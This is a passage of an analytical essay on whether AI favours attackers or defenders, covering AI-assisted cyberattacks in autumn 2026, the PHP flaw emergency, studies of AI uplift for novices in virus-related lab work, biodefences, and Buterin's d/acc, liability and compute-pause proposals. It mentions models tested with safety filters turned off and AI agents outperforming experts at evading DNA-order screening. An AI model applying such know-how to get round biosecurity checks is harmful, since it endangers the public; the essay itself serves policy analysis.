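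The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness and said that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw, which is partly reassuring. But if an attack becomes easier and defending against it does not, the balance shifts toward attackers, even if the attack is an old one. The assessment therefore shows that attackers gained, but "marked rise" is too vague to show how much.

Some of the weaknesses were mistakes that organizations make in setting up their own systems. The agency's examples were a forgotten access key and an unprotected connection between programs. No software maker can publish a fix that repairs such mistakes for everyone, so each organization has to find and correct its own.

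Defenders have AI agents too, but they can't use them as freely. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defense isn't mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* similarly warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. One likely reason is that mistakes are worse for defenders. An attacker whose agent fails can try again, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network causes the disruption it was meant to prevent. On the other hand, the programs behind the autumn attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect. Defenders could lose this advantage if someone builds quieter ones.

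The best numbers come from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. From April to June, the commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorized access a month. It received 303 in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), a staff article on Nippon.com. The daily rate therefore rose about fivefold from September to October. Of the October cases, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people each, and four affected more than 10 million.

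These break-ins succeeded, so they are stronger evidence that attackers gained than any warning from an agency. They don't show that AI was the cause, though, since *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches are thought to have involved it. Reports can also rise faster than attacks, because one break-in at a supplier may oblige many of its customers to report. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a November attack on a single marketing service that affected about 2,200 companies. If each had filed a report, that attack would have produced more than twice as many reports as were filed in the first half of October. The same article cites a private survey that found 52 breaches at business cloud services in November, compared with fewer than ten a month until the summer. So the rise in attacks on suppliers is probably real, and especially worrying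 because a customer can't repair its supplier's systems.

Slow organizations seem to have made cyberattacks in Japan more damaging, as Murphy and Stone would predict. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* reports that security experts blame slow decisions inside Japanese organizations for letting the damage spread.

The US warning is less informative. On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) reported AI-assisted campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. (A presidential order requires the term "super intelligence" for AI.) Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the bureau didn't identify the targeted agencies or the attackers, and announced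 no arrests. She adds that another federal agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. These reports show more activity, but not whether a typical attack has become more likely to succeed. The widespread US computer outages of the preceding weeks are poor evidence that it has, since officials attributed most of them to technical faults.

Defenders might keep up by following the FBI's advice to let their systems cut off stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, with people reviewing the decision afterwards. This would give them abortive control at the speed of the attack, though it would also cause some false alarms.

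### The PHP emergency

The clearest gain for defenders came in October, when security researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites. The flaws let an outsider run their own programs on a web server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found them before attackers did.

The maintainers had planned to publish the fixes together with the details. *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that details leaked first, and that the maintainers released the fixes on October 21. Amazon had recorded an attempt to use the flaws four days earlier, according to *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026). *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several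 security companies also saw attempts before the fixes came out. OpenAI's claim may still be true, since researchers can find a flaw first and then lose their lead through a leak.

The last step in the chain, installing the update, can be hard. According to InfoQ's account of the day itself, people who ran websites spent it working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update, and how to tell whether they had installed it.

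The security company WatchTowr saw attempts to exploit both flaws on the day the fixes came out. Alspach notes that its report didn't establish how many organizations attackers had broken into. The episode still counts as a gain for defenders, because without the researchers' work an attacker might have found the same flaws while nobody else was looking for them. The size of the gain is unclear, because Equifax's attackers went unnoticed for 76 days and some of the PHP attackers may also have gone unnoticed.

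PHP's maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws in November. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that one of them came from an incomplete fix in October. Website owners who had updated PHP in October had to update it again.

### Mature software and the years before it

People who say AI favors defense in computer security and people who say it favors attack may both be right, because they are often talking about different times. AI may favor attack while it is quickly finding flaws in code that people wrote decades ago, and defense later, once it has searched mature software so thoroughly that few flaws remain.

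Murphy and Stone expect a significant shift toward defense in the long run, because AI will review code before anyone uses it, and code will have fewer errors per line. They also expect defenders to become decisively better at spotting intruders in their networks, since an intruder must eventually act and a defender can watch everything. But they take no position on whether software will have fewer flaws in total. For example, if AI halved the number of errors per line and companies wrote four times as much code, the number of flaws would double.

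In mature software, people would find fewer serious flaws each month even as their tools improved. Neither Linux nor PHP showed this pattern in autumn 2026. That isn't evidence against the optimists, since discoveries would also surge at the start of a successful cleanup, but it does mean their view is still a forecast.

Even if software were flawless, attackers could still exploit forgotten keys, careless suppliers and employees who can be tricked. The transition will also take longer for some organizations than for others. A large software company might finish it in a year or two, while a factory may keep a machine for twenty years even though nobody can update its built-in computer. A release could therefore be safe for the software company but still dangerous for the factory.

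### How close this comes to mass harm

The strongest form of the argument against diffusion applies only to a technology that would let a few people kill millions or wreck the world economy. The attacks of autumn 2026 were far less severe. Officials described stolen data, downtime and intruders in networks.

The number of people affected can make these attacks look worse than they were. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10 percent of the world's population, or about 800 million people, but leaves humanity able to recover. The Japanese leaks since April add up to 260 million, nearly a third of that, from one country in half a year. But the total counts many people several times, and someone whose address has leaked is harmed far less than someone living through a plague, one of Grey and Segerie's examples.

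Money is a better measure here. WannaCry caused $4 billion in losses, about one twenty-thousandth of the world's economic output that year. Bostrom's threshold of devastation is roughly a halving of world GDP for a decade. To reach it, attackers would have to cause about ten thousand times WannaCry's damage every year, while everyone else failed to repair, replace or disconnect anything.

A much worse attack is still possible, but it would probably have to spread by itself, destroy equipment or data permanently, and hit services that keep people alive in many places at once. WannaCry had some of these features, since it spread by itself and severely disrupted Britain's National Health Service for a day. The intruders who gained footholds this autumn may not have used them yet, so they could already be in a position to do more harm than has been reported so far.

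Attackers' motives make this less likely but don't rule it out. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Most criminals want money, and a victim whose business has collapsed can't pay. A government at war might well want to shut down an enemy's power grid, but it could probably do so without waiting for a public release.

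The evidence so far supports a weaker objection to spreading AI that finds software flaws, namely that doing so causes more crime while organizations catch up. The harm falls mainly on slow organizations and their customers, who are least able to use the model to protect themselves.

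## Judging the balance in biology

PHP's maintainers could protect any website with an update, but nobody can send out an update for the human body. A bank can use a flaw-finding model to repair its own systems, but owning a dangerous virus doesn't make anyone less vulnerable to other people's viruses. The owner could threaten to retaliate, but only if he could find out who had attacked him, which can take years. The FBI needed almost seven years to name a suspect for the anthrax letters of 2001, and people still dispute whether the COVID-19 virus came from an animal market or a laboratory. Giving everyone an equal share of such weapons would therefore provide very little control, even responsive control.

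### Why attackers seem to have the advantage

Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that attackers may currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. They cite only one study for this, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute.

Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarizes the study's argument as resting on five general differences between attackers and defenders, four of which favor attackers. A pathogen multiplies by itself, while people have to discover, test, approve, make and distribute each vaccine. Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response teams cost billions. An attacker can choose the time, the place and the pathogen, from more than 1,500 known to infect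 humans. An attacker who fails can try again, while one failure of defense could be catastrophic. Defenders have more money, better laboratories and no need to hide, but this advantage could shrink as the technology gets cheaper.

These features are general and unmeasured, so they suggest which way the balance leans but not how far. Some are also weaker than they look. The cost gap, for example, narrows when we count failed attempts. If an attempt costs $500,000 and one in five starts an epidemic, as Righetti assumes, each epidemic costs the attacker $2.5 million. That is still only 1/2,000 of the $5 billion cost of defense, but much of that $5 billion would be worth spending anyway because of natural diseases. A failed attacker also can't always try again, since he may infect himself or attract the police.

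The 1,500 pathogens are a serious problem for vaccines, most of which work against one disease. But a good mask filters out a new virus about as well as it filters out flu.

### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Attackers benefit from these advantages only if they can make a pathogen. Righetti estimated that about 89,000 people could engineer a virus without help from AI. That number would rise if AI could guide novices through the laboratory work.

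The largest trial so far found little sign of this. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that used harmless materials to model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The others had the internet without AI.

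Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further in most of the procedures. The researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks because so few people had finished. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have hindered people slightly or helped them quite a lot.

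The trial was too small to be conclusive. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But the trial also made the work easier than an attacker would find it, since an attacker would have to find materials, set up a laboratory and combine the steps into one project.

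AI helps novices much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks related to biosecurity. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent range, 2.63 to 6.87). Scale Labs, which ran the study with several partners, reports that the novices with AI also beat trained experts on several of the tests.

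One explanation for the gap between the two trials is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it than by reading about it. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better written advice will help novices only a little.

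But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This makes the trial considerably less reassuring, because better models can remove the obstacle of inaccurate advice without any change in the novices. It would take another laboratory trial to show whether novices would now succeed.

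*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is an unreliable safeguard, since some misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this claim. Its designers had expected growing cells to be difficult for people without a teacher, but more than half of the participants without AI managed it. Even so, about 94 percent of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, so inexperience still seems to stop most people.

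Other trials have tested only planning. Bengio and colleagues describe one by Anthropic in which AI without safeguards substantially helped with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier planning studies had found little or no effect. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the help that novices got from the developer's new AI model, Beam, with the help they got from Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The trial was small and produced no statistically significant result. Comparing each new model only with the last one can also hide a growing risk, because small increases compound. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 10 percent, it ends up 2.6 times as high.

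People with some training may benefit more than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university-level biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Righetti also thinks people with more biological training are more likely to try. A trial of novices could therefore miss much of the danger.

Even if AI greatly improves laboratory performance, the danger might rise by a smaller proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a future version of the trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Doubling Righetti's estimate of the risk without AI would add about 2,000 expected deaths a year. That is a serious harm, but a restriction that delayed an important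 medicine could cause as many deaths.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, which helps prevent misuse. The computer comparison is fast and cheap, but investigating suspicious orders costs more because it takes staff time.

Screening doesn't require anyone to know in advance who the attacker is, though it works better when companies check their customers. Many large companies already screen voluntarily, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't, so a careful company can't protect the public by itself. Common rules and someone to enforce them would help.

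AI could strengthen either side. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, AI agents have done better than the median human expert on test tasks that included evading screening. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends that companies that make DNA also check the records of how a design was created before producing it. This could catch a dangerous design that resembles nothing on the list, but only if the designer used tools that keep accurate records. Someone who runs an open model on his own computer can delete the records.

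### Detecting an outbreak early

Doctors may notice a strange illness only after many people have caught it. Wastewater testing can detect it sooner, because infected people may shed a virus before they see a doctor. One sample covers everyone connected to the same sewer, so testing costs little per person.

Ordinary tests check for particular pathogens. Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so it can also detect a pathogen nobody was looking for. Much wastewater testing began during the COVID-19 pandemic, but metagenomic sequencing of wastewater is much less common.

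If infections double every four days, a warning three weeks earlier comes when there are about one thirty-eighth as many infections. AI could help provide earlier warnings by searching sequencing data for unusual patterns. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls on the United States to invest in AI for disease surveillance and diagnosis.

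An outbreak can be detected without identifying the attacker, or even knowing that there was an attack. But a warning protects people only if somebody acts on it. A workshop report from CGSR (2026), a research center at the US government's Livermore laboratory, describes a "boom-and-bust cycle" of White House interest in biosecurity leadership over nearly 30 years. A town can still test its own sewage when that interest fades, but it would struggle to trace an outbreak across a country.

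### Protective equipment and cleaner air

A respirator is a close-fitting mask that filters the air its wearer breathes. US workplace regulators assume that a properly fitted N95, a common disposable type that costs around a dollar, cuts the wearer's exposure to particles to about a tenth. A reusable rubber respirator costs perhaps $40, so giving one to everybody in a country of 100 million would cost about $4 billion, plus the cost of replacement filters. An attack might still be far cheaper, but many governments could afford this defense.

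Respirators work immediately against anything that spreads through the air, whoever released it. AI adds little, beyond perhaps helping engineers design better respirators. Few households keep a good supply, and hospitals ran short in 2020. People also have to know when to put them on, and they don't fit small children well.

Cleaner indoor air requires less of people. Ventilation and filters remove germs from a room, and ultraviolet light can disable them. Conventional germicidal ultraviolet can injure skin and eyes, so installers have to keep it away from people. Far-ultraviolet light, at a wavelength of about 222 nanometers, penetrates living tissue much less and can shine in an occupied room. *Bioweapons*, a wiki's overview of the field, reports that it works against more than 95 percent of airborne pathogens and calls it harmless. That is probably too confident, because the lamps can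 produce ozone and evidence about exposure over many years is limited.

A portable filter costs a few hundred dollars or less. Far-ultraviolet lamps often cost more, and few buildings have them. AI again contributes little, perhaps by helping decide where to place the equipment. Clean air is especially valuable because it can protect people before anybody detects an outbreak. It gives much less protection to two people talking face to face, so removing 95 percent of the germs from a room's air would not prevent 95 percent of infections.

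Defenses like these don't have to be perfect. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If cleaner air prevents 40 percent of infections, the number falls to 1.8, and the epidemic keeps growing. If respirators then prevent half of the remaining infections, it falls to 0.9, and the epidemic shrinks. Some people can go unprotected and still benefit from their neighbors' precautions, unlike in the earlier tunnel example, where one bad lock exposed every building.

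### Faster vaccines

Scientists designed the first COVID-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. No country authorized one after full trials until about eleven months later, and vaccines took much longer to reach most of the world. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, wants to cut the time from sequence to usable vaccine to 100 days. That is still a goal, and the 100 days don't include the time needed to vaccinate everybody.

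Even a vaccine that arrives within 100 days is not much use unless other measures slow the epidemic. If infections double every four days, one case becomes about 33 million in that time. If masks, cleaner air and isolation stretch the doubling time to ten days, one case becomes about a thousand.

AI can help design vaccines and drugs, but design was already the quickest step. Cutting it from three days to three minutes would not speed up trials, manufacturing or delivery. AI would save more time if it could shorten trials or help find drugs that work against many viruses and that governments could stockpile in advance.

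A vaccine works even if nobody identifies the attacker, but its makers must know which pathogen to target. Vaccines also depend on central institutions more than the other defenses do, because regulators must approve them and few organizations can make hundreds of millions of doses.

### Which protection people can own

Defenses that need no permission from a central authority fit the republican ideal best, because no official can grant or withhold access to them as a favor or a threat. The table compares the defenses by whether they need such permission and whether they work against a previously unknown pathogen.

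| Defense | Works against a new pathogen | Who can own or run it |
|---|---|---|
| DNA-order screening | Sometimes, if it resembles a known one | DNA companies, under common rules |
| Wastewater sequencing | Often | Towns, though a wider response needs the state |
| Respirators | Yes, if it spreads through the air | Individuals and employers |
| Cleaner indoor air | Yes, if it spreads through the air | Owners of buildings |
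| Vaccines | Usually only after months of work | Manufacturers and governments |

Respirators and cleaner air do best on both counts, so they suit Buterin's program of defense without a central authority. They also give people control without any power to harm others. But local ownership does not always give each person control, since a tenant may depend on her landlord for clean air and a pupil depends on the school.

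Respirators can't replace the central defenses. They don't stop a disease that spreads through food or insects, and nobody can wear one for the rest of their life. People would still need a vaccine and would still depend on whoever decides who gets it first.

### Whether biological design can spread like software

Some of the capability has already spread. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of AI tools for biology that rated 23 percent of the highest-performing ones as having high potential for misuse. Of these, 61.5 percent were fully open source, so about one in seven of the highest-performing tools were both risky and open to anyone. Another study found that only 3 percent of 375 tools had any safeguards.

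People disagree about what the tools can do. Researchers have used an AI model trained on genetic sequences to generate working viruses that infect bacteria. Bengio and colleagues call this the first case of AI designing a whole genome. The blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, thinks this description overstates the achievement. She compares it to training a model on many copies of one poem, giving it the opening lines and admiring it for writing poetry. If she is right, the model mainly produced variations on its training data, and the result is weak evidence that AI can invent a new disease, though a variation on a dangerous virus could still be dangerous.

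The tools are also getting easier to use. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly run some design procedures on their own, which makes those procedures available to people who couldn't operate the tools themselves. The agents also let experts test many more designs. But someone still has to make a design in a laboratory and find out whether it works.

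A developer should not release a capability that substantially helps people make or enhance a contagious human pathogen on the same terms as one that finds software flaws. Defenders can't turn a vaccine design into protection as quickly as software maintainers can release a patch. Most people would also gain no protection from having the tool themselves, though they could benefit greatly from a vaccine that somebody else designed with it.

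The danger of some biological tools does not justify restricting all of biology. A tool that improves crops or predicts the shape of an ordinary protein may add very little danger, and researchers without well-funded laboratories depend on open tools. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a narrower approach, in which scientists build large shared collections of biological data and only legitimate researchers get access to the parts easiest to misuse.

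The best of the laboratory trials found at most a modest benefit from AI, which makes the case for restriction less certain. But that trial tested models from mid-2025, and a developer can't withdraw a newer model if the next trial finds that it gives a large benefit. The case for restriction would weaken if cleaner air and respirators became common enough to stop most airborne outbreaks before a vaccine was ready. Few buildings or households have that protection today.

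## Strengthening defenders: what defensive acceleration can and cannot do

Air filters and respirators protect people without giving anyone a new weapon. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, wants societies to develop technologies like these faster in every field where people can attack each other. He introduced this program as "d/acc" in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential.

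The last of these comes from an older idea, differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Buterin adds that the protection shouldn't depend on a central authority. With enough of this protection, many people could hold powerful technology without living at one another's mercy or needing a ruler to keep them safe.

### Mountains, castles and air filters

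Buterin sorts technologies by how much they favor defense over attack and by how small a group can use them. A medieval castle favored defense, but only a lord could afford one, and the peasants depended on him for shelter. A small group can use a cheap pistol, but it favors attack. An air filter favors defense and can be used by a small group. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he says he wants defense like that of democratic Switzerland, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism".

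Buterin argues that free societies do best where defense is easy. Mountains helped protect Switzerland, which leaves major decisions to referendums and gives its regions much power. They also helped stateless peoples in the highlands of Southeast Asia stay independent. On the open steppe, people had to conquer or be conquered. Where attack is easy, Buterin expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest. This is close to Hobbes's view, except that Buterin wants to make defense easier instead of appointing a sovereign.

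The historical examples support only part of this. Afghanistan has mountains too, and Swiss women couldn't vote in national elections until 1971. Mountains can keep out an invader, but they don't protect people from a local warlord or a domineering husband. Buterin partly accepts this, noting that a faraway emperor can leave room for local bosses to steal and oppress.

Schmidt's account of control is a better argument for d/acc than geography is. In the earlier example, two people have $10,000 each, an attack costs $100, and stopping one costs $10,000. If a new defense lowers the cost of stopping an attack to $50, each person can still launch a hundred attacks but can now stop two hundred. This gives them both preventive control, so their equal power now protects them.

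### Spreading the technology itself

Buterin's third essay on the subject, *Balance of power* (December 2025), goes beyond defensive tools. He argues that the inefficiency of large organizations and the spread of knowledge to rivals used to hold back big governments and companies. He thinks both limits have weakened, because automation lets fewer people run a larger organization, and a company can sell the use of a product while keeping control of how it works.

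He therefore proposes that governments mandate more diffusion. The European Union already requires phones to use a standard charging port, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to lock customers in. Bans on non-compete agreements let employees take their know-how to a rival. Some software licenses have a similar effect without a government mandate, because they require anyone who distributes a modified program to publish the changes.

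These examples concern ordinary products, and a rule that is sensible for charging ports would be reckless for pathogen design. Buterin recognizes the danger and says that d/acc exists to make a world of less concentrated power safer, given that the world may be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense. But if diffusion needs defense to be safe, the defense has to come first, and a government that mandated diffusion on a fixed schedule could force it before the defenses were ready.

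Governments may also not know what they are spreading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, argues that AI will gain abilities nobody anticipated, and that some could be terrifying if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead. He wrote this just after US agencies and large technology companies had urged everyone to move quickly to new encryption, following advances in code-breaking. Replacing the world's encryption takes a long time, and the danger in the meantime depends greatly on whether one careful developer or thousands of strangers can break the old kind. His argument assumes that the leading companies are careful and can protect their models from theft.

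Buterin himself had doubts in 2023 about relying on many rival AIs to keep each other in check. If every AI improves at the same exponential rate, a leader that is twice as capable as its rival stays twice as capable. But if more capable systems also improve at a faster rate, its relative lead grows. Suppose a system twice as capable gains ability four times as fast, and the leader starts out twice as capable as its rival. By the time the leader's capability has grown fivefold, it will be six times as capable as its rival.

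Diffusion also takes continual work. Ethereum's community tries to keep any one version of its software from running most of the network, and the share of the most popular version, Prysm, fell from over 70 percent to under 45 percent. Buterin attributes the drop to deliberate coordination rather than the market. He warns that once AIs are more powerful than people, no outside force may be able to restore the balance.

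### What a defense has to achieve

Better defense makes diffusion safe only if it arrives before the attack spreads, is affordable to the people most exposed, works even when no one knows who the attacker is, and doesn't make people dependent on whoever supplies it.

Buterin's optimism about timing comes partly from past successes. London's air is far cleaner than it was in 1952, and the ozone layer is recovering. He says that new technology often solves the problems caused by the previous generation of technology, provided people make an effort. But those problems left people decades to respond, which a contagious pathogen would not. The ozone layer is also an odd example for d/acc, since it is recovering because governments agreed to restrict the chemicals that damaged it.

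He has described what success would look like in biology. In a story set in 2042, people's pocket air testers detect a new virus within a day or so of scientists sequencing it. Filters already clean most indoor air. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected, and this is enough to end the outbreak.

This might not be enough for a worse disease. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Buterin imagined a plague in which each infected person infects 18 others, and estimated that filtering could cut this to nine or fewer. Suppose filtering cuts the number to nine, and 60 percent of people follow the rules so well that they neither catch the virus nor pass it on. If people mix at random, each case still infects 9 × 0.4, or 3.6, others, because the remaining 40 percent can catch the virus, so the epidemic continues to grow.

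With filters and masks, the outbreak grows much more slowly. If each round of infection takes six days, there are five rounds in a month. One case would lead to nearly two million new cases in the fifth round with no defenses, but to about 600 with filters and masks. That would leave more time for the next part of Buterin's plan, a vaccine that local facilities could make within weeks. The plan depends on having the filters, masks and vaccine equipment in place before the outbreak.

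Affordability is harder to judge. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that many useful measures against disease can be taken without authoritarianism and with perhaps $5 billion of government money at most. That is about 60 cents for each person alive, so it might pay for research and testing but not for an air filter in every home. People in crowded housing are among the most exposed to airborne disease, and they are often the least able to buy a filter. Unless somebody else pays, a defense can exist for years without reaching them.

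A defense that works without identifying the attacker can also reduce the need for surveillance. Buterin points out that the more secure the internet is, the less reason governments have to invade people's privacy in search of hackers. When people can't agree on who is attacking, as in disputes about misinformation, he favors tools like Community Notes on X, which adds a correction to a post when people who usually disagree politically both find the correction helpful. This doesn't require an official judge of truth, though some critics think the system has done far too little.

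A defense must also be much more reliable when many people have the weapon. In the earlier example, a billion holders included a thousand attackers. Even if defenders stop 99.9 percent of the attacks, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, they would have to stop all but one attack in 100,000. With only 100,000 holders, stopping nine in ten attacks would achieve the same 1 percent. These figures leave out that good defenses can also make each successful attack less deadly. Replacing restrictions on mass-harm weapons with d/acc would therefore require nearly perfect defenses, but much less reliable ones can be enough if the restrictions stay in place.

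### When one provider holds the shield

Suppose a single company runs the only AI system able to protect hospitals from AI-assisted attacks. Even if it charges little and treats every customer fairly, it can still cut off a hospital that displeases it, perhaps in the middle of an attack. The company is in the position of the kindly master, because the hospital now depends on it for protection from many strangers.

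Buterin makes a similar argument against people who want to spread technology without caring whether it favors defense. Where attack is easy, he says, there is a constant risk of either a catastrophe or a protector who takes power permanently. Frightened people may accept the protector willingly, which makes him harder to remove later.

Defense has already concentrated power in smaller ways. Buterin gives the example of email, which in principle anyone can run on their own server. Spam made filtering necessary, and a few large providers now handle so much of the world's email that people with new or private servers struggle to get their messages accepted. Most people are better off with the filters, but people have little recourse if a large provider blocks their messages.

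Starlink, the satellite internet service, is a more serious case. Buterin praises it for keeping Ukraine connected during the war with little infrastructure on the ground. But it belongs to one company, SpaceX, whose head, Elon Musk, said in 2023 that he had refused an emergency request to activate the service as far as Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, because he believed the purpose was to attack the Russian fleet. Whether or not he was right, Ukraine was relying on a service whose owner could decide which operations it would support.

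Buterin returned to the problem in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had defended a strategy called Plan C. Under Plan C, AI companies that care about safety build as large a lead as they can, pause together when AI becomes truly dangerous, and work on making it safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. Buterin thinks this is in practice the same as openly seeking dominance, since in both cases a group accelerates because it believes it is the good side. *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (EconoTimes, 2026) also reports his argument that if several laboratories followed such a plan, each could see the others as dangerous, which would lead to an arms race.

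Alexander has a reasonable case for giving closed models a lead over open ones, though not a permanent one. His Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones, and argues that if the closed models are safe, they could be used during that time to warn people and prepare defenses. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the gap at about three months. Either would be long enough to repair many software flaws, but not to install air-cleaning equipment in a country's schools.

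Buterin's alternative combines publicly available models with distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders, according to *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (EconoTimes, 2026). The article also mentions splitting model weights, presumably so that several holders would have to cooperate to run a model. That would spread control of the model without giving each holder a separate weapon, as in the earlier example, where the leaders could fire only if three of the five agreed.

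Many companies share part of his worry. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July letter in which 235 companies warned that closed models are not inherently safe, because attackers can breach them and users can misuse them. The signers included Nvidia and Amazon, which have a commercial interest in wide use of AI. The letter's signers are right that a single supplier can fail everyone at once, but a breach of a closed model doesn't always spread its weights widely.

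The hardest practical problem is that affordable protection tends to make people dependent on whoever provides it. For a clinic with no security staff, the cheapest protection is a service that somebody else manages. Owning a copy of the software would give the clinic little independence in practice. It would do better with several competing services that use common standards, a contract that prevents sudden disconnection, and a court or regulator that enforces the contract. A public service under democratic control could also work. All of these depend on institutions, so d/acc needs Pettit's constitutional route to protect people who can't defend themselves.

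### Liability and a pause button

Critics of Buterin's first essay argued that if AI that outperforms people at nearly everything is only a few years away, societies can't wait decades for better defenses and have to slow down the dangerous technology as well. Buterin found this criticism the most compelling. In 2025 he conceded that he had offered no specific way to slow the technology down, and he described two possible fallbacks.

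The milder one is liability, which lets people sue for harm that AI causes. Buterin would start with users, because they decide what the AI does. Since some users are anonymous or too poor to pay, he would also consider holding liable the companies that offer AI as a service and the developers that build it. His more unusual suggestion is to make people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give every owner of a server or a laboratory a strong reason to secure it.

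Liability could also be unfair. A small clinic might have to pay for an attack that went through its computers, even if it could not have afforded to prevent the attack. A rule that applied only to large organizations, or that excused owners who had taken reasonable care, would avoid the worst cases. Liability does little to deter attackers who are willing to die, and Buterin acknowledges that militaries would escape it.

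If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would favor the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware, but not consumer laptops, would contain a chip that let it run only if it received three signatures every week, each from a different major international body. At least one body would have no military ties. The signatures would cover all machines at once, so the bodies could not keep one company's computers running while stopping another's.

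This scheme is central control, and proposing it means accepting that dispersed defenses may not be ready in time. Because the machines need all three signatures, any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's advanced AI by refusing to sign. If each had a 1 percent chance of refusing for a bad reason in a given year, the chance of a wrongful shutdown that year would be about 3 percent. The scheme also needs inspectors, and it relies on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips, which is itself a concentration of power.

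But the design avoids much of what makes central control dangerous. A body could not shut down its rivals' computers while keeping its own side's running. Nor could it spy on people or choose who receives protection. This is closer to a law that binds everyone than to the lead that Plan C would give a few companies. Pettit would also require that ordinary citizens have some control over the signers, and Buterin doesn't explain how they would get it.

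Buterin calls both fallbacks "temporary stopgaps", because a task that takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. This seriously limits the pause, because if the defenses aren't ready by then, governments will have to choose between accepting the danger and extending the controls to everyone's laptop, the sort of intrusion he designed the scheme to avoid.

### Help for attackers and delay among defenders

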